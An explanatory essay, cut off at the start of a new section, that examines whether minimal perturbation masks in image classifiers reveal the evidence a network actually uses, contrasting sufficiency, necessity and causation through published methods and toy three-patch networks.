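# Do minimal perturbation masks show the evidence a neural network uses?

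## What is a perturbation mask, and how is the smallest one found?

A perturbation mask marks which parts of a neural network's input, usually a photograph, stay visible and which are replaced with something uninformative, such as grey or blur. Researchers search for the smallest visible region that preserves a particular output, or the smallest region whose removal destroys it, and offer that region as the explanation for the output. The technique developed around image classifiers, where it is easiest to understand.

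An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one number for each category on a fixed list, such as "golden retriever" or "flute". A final step, the softmax, usually turns the raw numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The score is the number for the category being explained. Many classifiers learn from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that most researchers use with a list of 1,000 categories. A classifier computes the score using millions of learned parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a particular score directly from them.

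A saliency map is a heatmap over the photograph in which the brighter pixels supposedly mattered more to the classifier's score. One early method computes the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, pointed out a problem with this method when the classifier is linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The gradient is then the list of weights, which is the same for every photograph, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular one.

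The alternative is to cover part of the image and run the classifier again. Earlier occlusion methods slid a patch across the image and recorded how far the score fell at each position. This method is easy to understand, but it tests only one patch of one size at a time. If two regions matter jointly, a single sliding patch can miss both. A mask can hide any combination of regions at once, but this requires searching through an enormous number of possible masks.

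### Faithful is not the same as convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of an explanation that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A mask that closely outlines the dog in a photograph labelled "dog" looks right to almost everyone, but it is unfaithful if the network got its answer from the leash.

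Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this case, since the judge has no reason to distrust it. They also describe an imaginary explanation system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would lead them to distrust the wrong predictions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

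From this they conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need it explained. They also rule out using human-provided correct answers, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. By that standard, the pointing game, a popular test of saliency maps, tests plausibility, because it counts how often the brightest point of the map lands on the object that people have labelled.

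Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Any explanation short of the full model leaves out information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails.

### The deletion game and the preservation game

Fong and Vedaldi framed the choice of what to hide as an optimisation problem. Their mask m gives each pixel u a value m(u) between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel unchanged, 0 replaces it completely, and values in between mix the original with the replacement. The original photograph is x₀, the masked photograph is Φ(x₀; m), and the score is f.

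The first decision is what to put in the hidden places. Ideally one would use the photograph as it would have looked without the object, but nobody has access to the process that produced the photograph. Fong and Vedaldi settled for three stand-ins:

- Constant: the pixel becomes m(u)·x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))·μ₀, where μ₀ is an average colour.
- Noise: the pixel becomes m(u)·x₀(u) + (1 − m(u))·η(u), where η(u) is random Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel.
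- Blur: the pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood widens as m(u) falls, up to a maximum width (standard deviation) of σ₀ = 10.

(The 2017 formula for blur prints the width as σ₀·m(u), which would blur exactly the pixels that the mask is supposed to keep. The 2019 follow-up has 1 − m(u) in that place, and this is the reading that fits the rest of the method.)

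In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to hide as little as possible while making the score collapse. The best mask is the one that minimises

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(Φ(x₀; m)).

The expression ‖1 − m‖₁ adds up 1 − m(u) over all the pixels, so it measures how much of the photograph the mask hides. The second term is the score that remains after masking. The constant λ controls how strongly hiding is penalized. A high λ gives small masks that may leave part of the score, and a low λ gives larger masks that eliminate it. The resulting mask is called a deletion mask.

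The preservation game runs the other way. The aim is to keep as little as possible while the score stays high, and the best mask minimises

λ‖m‖₁ − f(Φ(x₀; m)).

Now the first term measures how much stays visible, and the minus sign rewards a high score. The result is a preservation mask.

Neither formula works well as it stands. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, explains the two restrictions that a useful mask needs. It has to be small, because a mask that blurs the whole photograph will certainly destroy the score and teaches nobody anything. It also has to be smooth, because a mask with an intricate pattern can in effect draw a different object onto the photograph. The 2017 experiments ran into this second problem: the search was strongly drawn to artefacts, odd patterns that break the classifier without removing the object. So the final deletion objective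 has three terms:

λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E[f(Φ(x₀(· − τ); m))].

The first term is the penalty for hiding, as before. The middle term measures how sharply the mask changes from one place to the next, raises each change to the power β, and adds up the results over the whole mask. With β = 3, one abrupt edge adds far more to this sum than the same change spread over several steps. The last term is the score averaged over small random shifts τ of the photograph, called jitter. A mask that works only when it lines up exactly with some texture loses its advantage once the photograph moves by a pixel or two.

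A computer then adjusts the mask by gradient descent. It repeatedly calculates which small change to each mask value would lower the objective most, and makes that change. Fong and Vedaldi ran 300 rounds of this on GoogLeNet, a standard classifier of the time, with blur as the replacement. Instead of individual pixels, they adjusted a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells, which they enlarged eightfold and softened before applying it as the mask.

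They set λ₁ to 0.0001, so hiding all 784 cells adds less than 0.08 to the objective. Leaving the smoothness term aside, lowering the probability by one more percentage point offsets the penalty for hiding another 100 cells, about an eighth of the photograph. The mask is the smallest one under that trade-off, and a different λ₁ would give a different mask.

The starting mask also mattered. Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"* that they tried random and uniform masks, but the search worked best when it started with a circle in the centre of the photograph, just big enough to suppress the score by 99%. This circle roughly covered the object from the outset. Starting there was sensible, but it meant that the search began with a guess about what the mask should cover.

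They also compared the deletion and preservation games and found that deletion gave better-looking heatmaps. They argue that there is always some evidence for a category to delete, but a difficult photograph may have a low score to begin with, and a preservation mask may not easily raise it without introducing artefacts. A few of the preservation masks were also numerically unstable. Most of the published pictures are therefore deletion masks.

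### The spoon and the jar

The paper's opening example is a photograph of a flute. The network's flute probability is 0.9973 for the original photograph and 0.0007 after the learned mask blurs part of it.

Another photograph, labelled "chocolate sauce", shows a jar filled with sauce and a spoon. The learned mask picked out the spoon, though most people would expect the jar to matter more. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by drawing a box around each object by hand and blurring what was inside. The network's score for "chocolate sauce" was 0.610 on the original photograph, 0.351 with the jar blurred, and 0.015 with the spoon blurred. They suggest this is because ImageNet's chocolate sauce photographs contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to be true when they looked through some of them.

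This is good evidence because the check is separate from the optimisation and uses a plain box instead of a finely tuned mask. The result also goes against what a person would have guessed, so the evidence doesn't depend on the explanation seeming plausible. A similar check on a pickup truck gave the same kind of result. Another saliency method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it to 0.018. However, these are only two photographs, and the explanation about spoons in the training data rests on an informal look.

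Fong and Vedaldi tested minimality more systematically by comparing their masks with heatmaps from other saliency methods. They cut off each method's heatmap at a series of thresholds and drew the tightest box around what remained. They then blurred the photograph inside each box and measured what fraction of the score was lost. For each method, they found the smallest box that suppressed the score by a given fraction. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average at 80, 90, 95 and 99% suppression.

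So the masks achieve the same effect with a smaller blurred region than the other methods need. But the test favoured the masks, because they were optimised to have a large effect on GoogLeNet while blurring a small region, which is also what the test measured. The other methods were not optimised for this. The result also does not show that the masks are the smallest regions that would have this effect, only that they are smaller than those from the other heatmaps.

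Fong and Vedaldi also used the masks to test a hunch that animals' faces generally matter more to the classifier than their feet. They compared the average mask values around the eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs from 76 kinds of animal. For all 76 kinds, the masks hid the eyes more strongly than the feet. People want masks to show what a network uses, but this result does so only if the network relies on what the masks hide.

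### Fixing the area

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticized the 2017 formula for adding three terms that measure a score, an area and a degree of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different settings of the constants give different masks, and the method provides no way to compare them.

Their remedy is to fix the mask's area and smoothness in advance, so that only the score is left to optimise. The mask must keep exactly a fraction a of the photograph, say 10%, and must come from a family of sufficiently smooth masks. The mask with the highest score among those that meet both conditions is called mₐ.

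To find the smallest mask, choose a threshold Φ₀ that counts as keeping the output, and try one area after another. The answer is

a* = min{a : f(Φ(x₀; mₐ)) ≥ Φ₀},

the smallest area whose best mask still reaches the threshold. Fong and colleagues call the mask at that area an extremal perturbation. In their experiments the threshold was the score of the untouched photograph, taken before the softmax.

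To hold the area fixed during gradient descent, Fong and colleagues sort the mask's thousands of values from lowest to highest and compare the sorted list with an ideal one: zeros for the part to hide, followed by ones for the part to keep. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, which gives a gradient to follow, whereas simply counting the values close to 1 would not. In a toy photograph of ten pixels with a target area of 20%, the ideal list is eight zeros and two ones. If the mask's sorted values are seven zeros, then 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the penalty is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, and gradient descent will push the 0.2 down and the 0.9 up. The penalty is the same wherever the two kept pixels are in the photograph, so their location depends only on the score. The penalty is still multiplied by a weight, but the weight can be as large as the computer's arithmetic allows, since the aim is to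 meet the target almost exactly rather than to balance it against the score.

To keep the mask smooth, the method places a soft-edged bump at each cell of a coarse mask and gives each pixel roughly the highest value among the overlapping bumps. Taking the maximum keeps a fully visible cell at 1, whereas ordinary smoothing would average it with its neighbours and dim it. It also guarantees that the mask never changes faster than the edge of a bump does.

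The experiments used VGG16, another standard classifier, and six areas: 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the photograph. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi show in *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"* (2019) that a* varied widely among the first 60 ImageNet validation photographs, from 5% for a mousetrap to 80% for one of the vultures. The new masks could also pick out several separate objects of the same kind, whereas the 2017 masks were always one connected blob. The two sets of masks came from different classifiers, which may explain some of this difference. But Fong and his colleagues attribute the blobs to the old smoothness term. If they are right, the 2017 method could not have shown two separate pieces of evidence even where the network relied on both.

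When Fong and colleagues kept about 15% of a photograph of a porcupine and blurred the rest, the score was higher than for the whole photograph. They use this example to illustrate how the score grows with the area kept. It also complicates the idea that a preservation mask restores the original situation, because the classifier processed the masked photograph differently from the original. Either something in the other 85% had lowered the score, or the mask and blur together created stronger evidence for a porcupine than the original contained.

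They also tested whether, among areas below a*, larger ones always score at least as high as smaller ones. This held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation photographs, which they take to mean that the network mostly adds up evidence steadily. The figure probably overstates the support for this, because on a grid of six areas, a photograph with an a* of 5 or 10% has no two smaller areas to compare and so passes automatically.

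### When "no smaller mask works" is true

Fong and colleagues conclude from a single extremal mask that "any smaller mask does not result in an equally large response". If they are right, finding that one mask is enough to rule out all the smaller ones.

For any area a below a*, mₐ is by definition the best mask of that area, and it fell short of the threshold, so every other mask of that area falls short too. This argument holds only if mₐ really is the best mask, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Gradient descent stops at a local optimum, where no small change to the mask improves the score, although a quite different mask might score much higher. Failing to find a smaller mask that reaches the threshold therefore does not prove that none exists.

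Even with a perfect optimiser, the guarantee covers only the smooth masks in the allowed family and only the areas tested. A scatter of isolated pixels might succeed with less area. If the 10% mask fails and the 20% mask succeeds, the experiment gives an a* of 20%, although 12% was never tested.

Running the classifier once is enough to confirm that a given mask keeps the score up. The claim that no smaller mask would do so covers every smaller mask in the family, and these experiments do not prove it. In a weaker sense, a region is "minimal" if no part of it can be removed without losing the output. A region can meet this condition even when a smaller one elsewhere in the photograph also preserves the output.

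Newer methods have kept the general design. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) has a small neural network draw the mask, but keeps the sorted-list penalty and the search for the smallest area. SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the visible share of the photograph along with the mask. In *Extremal Contours* (2025), Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues allow only a single smooth outline, which a few numbers can describe, and play the preservation and deletion games at once. They started their search from nine places in the photograph and ended up on the same object each time, with slightly different boundaries. This suggests that local optima are less of a worry, at least for masks this restricted, but they note that a search is more likely to get stuck when it starts further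 from the main evidence, particularly with irregularly shaped objects.

### Used, or sufficient?

Even if the optimiser finds the smallest mask, it is not obvious what the mask shows about the network. Fong and Vedaldi describe it in two ways in the same paper. They introduce the method by saying that saliency aims to find the regions "used by the black box" to produce its output. Later, when discussing the results of the deletion game, they call the dog's face, the upper half of the truck and the spoon "minimally sufficient parts".

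These are different properties, and the deletion game tests a third one. Blurring the spoon made the score collapse, so the score depended on having the spoon there rather than a blur. Testing whether the spoon was sufficient would require keeping it and blurring everything else, and neither of the two boxes in the chocolate sauce example does this. Blurring the jar alone lowered the score by 0.259, so the spoon may well not have been sufficient without the jar.

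Saying that a network "used" some evidence is a claim about the computation it ran on the original photograph, which showed the jar, the spoon and everything else. Both games run the network on other photographs. In their introduction, Fong and Vedaldi distinguish what a network does from how it does it and say that they focus mainly on what it does. They measure an explanation's faithfulness by how well it predicts the network's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" more strictly, to mean accuracy about the reasoning behind the output. Even if a mask does very well by Fong and Vedaldi's measure, we need a further argument to show that it is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

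## How do sufficient, necessary and used evidence differ?

"Sufficient" evidence can mean a part of the photograph that is enough to keep the output, or a part whose removal is enough to change it. Fong and Vedaldi's tests show only that the spoon was sufficient in the second sense.

Four terms help to keep the ideas apart:

- A sufficient set keeps the output when we hide all the other features.
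- A contrastive set changes the output when we hide all its members together.
- An indispensable feature changes the output when we hide it alone.
- Used evidence is the features that took part in the computation behind the output on the unaltered input.

We can test for sufficient sets, contrastive sets and indispensable features by hiding parts of the input and running the network again, but it is harder to establish which evidence the network used.

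### Three patches and a cat

A hypothetical classifier answers "cat" if it detects patch B (say, the face), or if it detects both patch A (the ears) and patch C (the tail). It is given a photograph that shows all three, and it answers "cat".

If we hide everything except B, the output is still "cat", so {B} is a sufficient set. So is {A, C}. Both are minimal, because removing any patch from either set would change the output. {A, B} is also sufficient but not minimal, because B is sufficient alone. If the patches are the same size, the smallest preservation mask shows only B and leaves out A and C, even though they are also sufficient together.

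To remove the answer "cat", we must block both routes to it by hiding B and either A or C. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore {A, B} and {B, C}. No patch is indispensable, because hiding only one leaves a route open.

Some papers, such as *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025), call a contrastive set a "necessary" explanation. The name is a little misleading when the set has several members. For "cat", at least one of A and B must stay visible, but neither is necessary on its own.

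Now suppose the classifier follows a different rule and outputs "cat" only if it detects both A and C. Hiding A alone changes the output, so {A} is a contrastive set and A is indispensable. But A is not sufficient, because the classifier does not output "cat" when only A is visible. The same is true of C, so the smallest deletion mask would mark a single patch that is not sufficient for the output.

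Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and it wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. To test which words mattered, they replaced words with "plate", because the network treated the usual placeholder for an unknown word as positive in itself. Together, "read", "forget" and "movie" were enough for a positive prediction, and replacing any one of them with "plate" made the prediction negative. Watson and colleagues use "sufficient" for both results, but they specify whether keeping the words is sufficient to preserve the prediction or changing them is sufficient to flip it.

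### "Why?" and "why not?"

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), by Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, gives a stricter, logical version of these ideas. An abductive explanation ("why this prediction?") is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation ("why not a different one?") is a minimal set of features for which some change in their values, with the other features fixed, changes the prediction.

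To write this down, let v be the input, κ the classifier and c its prediction for v. Leaving minimality aside, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the condition for a set X to be an abductive explanation:

for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

The matching condition for a set Y to be a contrastive explanation appears in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023):

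there is an input x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

In the three-patch example, each patch is either visible or hidden, so the abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient sets, {B} and {A, C}, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal contrastive sets, {A, B} and {B, C}.

With real photographs, masks don't fully match the logical definitions, because a hidden pixel could take any colour and a mask tries only one replacement. If blurring a region changes the prediction, the region meets the contrastive condition, which requires only that some change to it has that effect. The abductive condition requires the prediction to hold for every possible content of the rest of the photograph, but a preservation mask tests just one. For example, a region that keeps the label "porcupine" against a blurred background might not keep it against a background full of flutes.

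Checking the abductive condition takes a solver. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) write a neural network as a list of linear constraints. They then go through the input features one at a time and drop each one if the solver can prove that the remaining features still guarantee the prediction. In the three-patch example, the result depends on the order. If we try A first, we can drop it. We then have to keep B, because C alone doesn't guarantee the prediction, but we can drop C, which leaves {B}. If we try B first, we can drop it, and then we have to keep both A and C.

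Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that one input can have several abductive explanations. Yet they define an explanation as the attributes that "directly contribute to the final output", and in the next sentence restate this as the attributes being sufficient to determine the result. These claims differ, because {B} guarantees the answer "cat" whether or not B contributed to it in this case.

### Each list determines the other

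Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family. It is minimal if removing any of its members would leave it with nothing in common with at least one of those sets.

In the three-patch example, the abductive explanations are {B} and {A, C}. A set that hits both must contain B and at least one of A and C, so the minimal ones are {A, B} and {B, C}, which are the contrastive explanations. The minimal sets that hit both of those are {B} and {A, C}, the abductive explanations again.

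Suppose we can change only the features in a set Y. If Y shares no features with some abductive explanation, that explanation's values stay fixed and guarantee the prediction, so no change to Y can overturn it. If Y includes at least one feature from every abductive explanation, the features outside Y do not contain a complete explanation. They therefore do not guarantee the prediction, and some change to Y will overturn it.

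Ignatiev and colleagues derive the result from contradictions. The statement that the features have their actual values contradicts the statement that the classifier predicts something other than c. A minimal set of feature values that preserves the contradiction is an abductive explanation, and a minimal set whose removal resolves it is a contrastive explanation. The general theorem comes from Reiter's work in the 1980s on model-based diagnosis, which aims to find which parts of a malfunctioning device could be faulty.

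The theorem relates complete lists. Someone who stops after finding {B} would wrongly expect hiding B to remove the answer "cat".

It is easy to find one sufficient set of features and overlook another. Ignatiev and colleagues did this when illustrating their definitions with a small decision tree, even though it has only four features and is shown in full. The tree predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. It predicts "skips" for anything long, and also for a short follow-up by an unknown author. For a short item that starts a new thread and has a known author, it predicts "reads", and they give {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation. But {short, known author} also guarantees "reads", because a short item by a known author gets that prediction whether it starts a new thread or is a follow-up.

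Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation and necessary if it appears in all of them. A necessary feature hits every abductive explanation by itself, so by the theorem it is a contrastive explanation with one member and is therefore indispensable. In the example, all three patches are relevant and none is necessary.

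For masks, which use one fixed replacement, the theorem is only guaranteed to hold if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that once part of the input is enough to produce an output, revealing more never changes that output. Real networks break this condition. Watson and colleagues' review network correctly classified "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. With a placeholder in every other position, either "choose" or "even" was enough for a negative prediction. According to the theorem, flipping the prediction should then require replacing both words, but replacing "choose" alone flipped it. So the network predicted "negative" when "even" was the only word left, but "positive" when every word except "choose" was present.

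Kelly and Chockler found the same thing with a photograph of a ladybug. A small set of pixels was enough for the classifier to label it "ladybug". When they revealed a few more pixels, the label changed to "eft", a young newt, although the classifier labelled the full photograph "ladybug". (The paper gives the number of extra pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.) With networks like these, we cannot work out the deletion masks from the preservation masks, so we have to search for both.

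### Degrees of sufficiency and necessity

Sufficiency and necessity can also be matters of degree. Watson and colleagues start with a probability distribution over inputs, for example all the ways of hiding parts of a photograph. They define the probability of sufficiency of a condition as how often the output occurs when the condition holds, and its probability of necessity as how often the condition holds when the output occurs:

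PS = P(output | condition), PN = P(condition | output).

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is like precision, in that it measures how reliably the condition brings about the output. The probability of necessity (PN) is like recall, because it measures what share of the cases with that output the condition covers.

There are eight ways to show or hide three patches, and the classifier answers "cat" in five of them. If all eight are equally likely, the measures come out as follows:

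| Condition | PS | PN |
|---|---|---|
| B is visible | 1 | 4/5 |
| A and C are visible | 1 | 2/5 |
| A is visible | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The conditions "B is visible" and "A and C are visible" together cover all five "cat" cases, so their combined probability of necessity is 1. We can use this figure to check for missed sets, because it would be below 1 if we had found {B} but not {A, C}.

These probabilities depend heavily on the distribution. If each patch is visible 90% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of sufficiency for "A is visible" rises from 0.75 to 0.99, because B or C is nearly always visible too. The classifier has not changed, and it still never answers "cat" when only A is visible.

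The word "necessity" also has more than one graded meaning. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines the probability of necessity as the probability that the output would have been different without the factor, given that both the factor and the output occurred. For patch B in our photograph this is 0, since A and C would have kept the answer at "cat". Watson and colleagues' measure gives B a score of 4/5. They point out that Pearl's necessity is a kind of sufficiency, because it measures whether the factor's absence is sufficient for a different output. The deletion game uses "sufficient" in the same sense.

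Other scores divide the credit differently. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by the proportion of abductive explanations that contain it. Each of the three patches appears in one of the two explanations, so each scores 1/2. Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit, favour B. To calculate them, we reveal the patches one by one in each of the six orders and note which patch turns the answer into "cat". B does so in four orders, and A and C in one each, so B's value is 2/3 and A and C get 1/6 each. Watson and colleagues show that a feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the sufficiency of a random set of features.

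Rankings of features can therefore disagree. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, studied classifiers that predict whether a drilling site holds oil or gas. They compared two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, with scores for necessity and sufficiency, and found cases where the features that a method ranked highest were not the most necessary or the most sufficient. They calculated the necessity score by changing one feature at a time and counting how often the output changed. For our photograph, the score would be 0 for all three patches. This is correct in that no single patch is indispensable, but readers could easily conclude that none of them matters.

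Watson and colleagues' method searches all combinations of features, so it can list every minimal sufficient set instead of just one. This is impractical for photographs, because even the coarse grid of 784 cells in Fong and Vedaldi's experiments has 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets. Watson and colleagues say that images would first need to be simplified substantially. In their experiment on spam emails, they reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

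### Two networks with the same outputs

Two networks could follow the cat classifier's rule in different ways. Suppose each has detectors for the three patches, with outputs a, b and c that are 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if not. Each also has a branch that checks for A and C together. Each network answers "cat" if b plus the branch's value is at least 1.

In Network 1 the branch's value is ReLU(a + c − 1), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The branch is on whenever A and C are both visible. In Network 2 the value is ReLU(a + c − 1 − b), so detecting B switches the branch off.

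| Visible patches | Output of both networks | A-and-C branch, Network 1 | A-and-C branch, Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | not cat | off | off |
| A | not cat | off | off |
| C | not cat | off | off |
| B | cat | off | off |
| A, B | cat | off | off |
| B, C | cat | off | off |
| A, C | cat | on | on |
| A, B, C | cat | on | off |

The two networks give the same output in every row. They differ internally only in the last row, the photograph we want to explain. There, the face and the combination of ears and tail both led to Network 1's answer, while only the face led to Network 2's. A method that uses only outputs must treat the two networks identically, however many masks it tries, so it cannot be right about the used evidence in both.

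Gradients do not help, because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients with respect to the input, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. One of their axioms, implementation invariance, requires an explanation method to give the same results for any two networks whose outputs agree on all inputs. They reason that training might arrive at either of two sets of parameters by chance, and that an explanation should not depend on which. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also adopts the axiom, on the grounds that attributions might otherwise carry information about things like the network's architecture.

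Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness depend on a related assumption, which they describe without endorsing, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Networks 1 and 2 are a counterexample, at least if switching off a branch counts as a difference in reasoning. The assumption also implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions, so a method that correctly reported the difference between Networks 1 and 2 would count as unfaithful.

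### Who broke the bottle?

Network 2 still does arithmetic with a and c when B is visible. If that were enough for "taking part in the computation", every pixel of every photograph would be used evidence, because an ordinary image network does arithmetic with all of them. Theories of causation offer a stricter test.

The simplest theory of causation is the "but-for" test, which says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it caused the bottle to shatter.

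Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from producing it, as here. In overdetermination, several causes operate together, and each would have been enough alone. If both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, neither throw passes the but-for test.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, handles both cases. His definition describes a situation as a set of variables, with equations that say how each depends on the others. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

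1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. If we hold some of the other variables at the values they actually had, there is a way of changing the facts that makes the outcome disappear.
3. No smaller part of the set meets these conditions.

One variable in the bottle example is whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. It did not, because the bottle was already broken. If we hold that variable at "did not hit" and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no choice of variables to hold fixed makes the bottle's breaking depend on it. If we leave out the variables for which rock hit, the two throws become interchangeable and the definition no longer distinguishes them.

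The same procedure works for the networks if we treat the A-and-C branch as a variable. Network 2 is a case of preemption, with B in Suzy's role. The branch was off, and if we hold it off and hide B, the answer "cat" disappears, so B alone is a cause. Hiding A or C makes no difference no matter what we hold fixed, so they are not causes.

In Network 1 the branch was on, and the answer "cat" was overdetermined because either the branch or B was enough to keep it. Hiding only B leaves the branch on, and hiding only A turns the branch off but leaves B. Changing the answer requires hiding A and B together, or B and C together, so {A, B} and {B, C} are causes and each of the three patches is part of at least one.

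We can also build a third network that switches B's contribution off whenever it detects A and C. Its outputs again match those of the other two for all eight combinations, but now A and C are each a cause on their own, and B is not part of any cause. The smallest preservation mask still shows B, the only one of the three patches that played no part in the answer, because {B} is still the smallest sufficient set.

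Before the work on masks, Walkingshaw and Erwig (2011) stressed the general point that the conditions under which an event occurs do not determine its causes. Their paper, *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation*, presents a small programming language for analysing causal diagrams. In their example, a private charges if a general or a major orders it, and both do. Either order counts as a cause in one diagram, but in another the general's order cancels the major's and is the only cause. The private charges under exactly the same conditions in both diagrams, even though the causes differ.

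Kelly and Chockler apply Halpern's definition to image classifiers, but their causal model contains only the pixels and the output, so their method needs no access to the network's internals. Their model is therefore also the same for all three of our networks, just as the children become interchangeable when we leave out which rock hit.

Halpern's definition of causation follows two earlier versions he proposed with Pearl, and he says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which variables we include. He shows that when lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to burn down a forest, each is only part of a cause. If we add variables for whether the fire came from the lightning only, the match only or both, the lightning and the match each become a cause on their own. For a neural network,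 we would have to choose whether the variables are single neurons, groups of neurons or whole layers. But no reasonable choice would make A a cause in Network 2, because B's detector alone determines the answer there.

It is unclear how often this happens in real networks. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who switch off one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Some language models contain backup components that take over when another one fails, a form of preemption. However, Mueller had no confirmed example of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and notes that the effects of parallel causes often add up, so removing one has a measurable effect.

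A measurable effect can still be very small. Suppose the network converts a raw score into a probability with the logistic function, the raw score is −5 without evidence, and each of two routes adds 10. With both routes, the score is 15 and the probability is practically 1. With one route, the score is 5 and the probability is 0.993. Removing half the evidence therefore lowers the probability by less than one percentage point, even though the raw score falls by two thirds.

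### Is it enough to explain what the network does?

A defender of masks could argue that this standard is too strict, because Fong and Vedaldi mainly wanted to explain what a network does, not how it does it. Networks 1 and 2 do the same thing.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, draws a similar distinction using David Marr's levels of explanation for cognitive systems. "What" questions concern which outputs a system produces for which inputs, "why" questions concern which features of the world this behaviour corresponds to, and "how" questions concern the internal process. He argues that different people need different answers. For example, the operator of a loan-assessment system needs to know what it does, while an engineer repairing it needs to know how it does it. He counts heatmaps among the tools for answering "what" and "why" questions.

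This reply works for claims about the function. "B is enough for 'cat'" and "hiding A and B removes 'cat'" are true of all three networks. Someone who only wants to predict how a network will respond to altered photographs can ignore its internals.

But accepting the reply means giving up Fong and Vedaldi's stated aim of finding the regions the network used. A single mask also still doesn't describe the function well, because a mask that shows B leaves out the other route to "cat". We would need the full list of minimal sets to describe how the output depends on the three patches.

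Some people also need to know what played a part in the actual decision. Huang and colleagues mention someone who wants to know whether a sensitive feature can occur in an explanation. Suppose the three patches are instead facts about a loan applicant, A is the applicant's nationality, and the output is a refusal. An examiner could establish from the outputs that changing A alone would not have changed the decision in any of the three networks. Nationality still played a part in the refusal in Network 1 and the third network, but not in Network 2, and no mask over the inputs could reveal this difference.

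Outputs do place some limits on what the network used. Halpern proves that anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the definition, so an indispensable feature is a cause however the network works inside. In the classifier that requires both A and C, we can tell from its outputs alone that both patches are causes.

Under his definition, a larger contrastive set also meets the second condition without our holding anything fixed, because hiding all its members changes the output. Either the whole set or some smaller part of it is a cause, so every contrastive set contains at least one feature that is a cause or part of one. In {A, B}, this is true of both patches in Network 1, B in Network 2 and A in the third network. A sufficient set may contain no such feature, as is the case for {B} in the third network. On this account, a successful deletion mask is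 better evidence of use than a successful preservation mask, although it may not identify which of the hidden features the network used.

The guarantee is weaker if the replacement itself affects the network's output. If a blurred patch looks like a dog, hiding almost any part of the image with it could change "cat" to "dog". The original patch would then count as a cause of "cat" only because its replacement looks like a dog.

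## Why does one prediction have many minimal masks?

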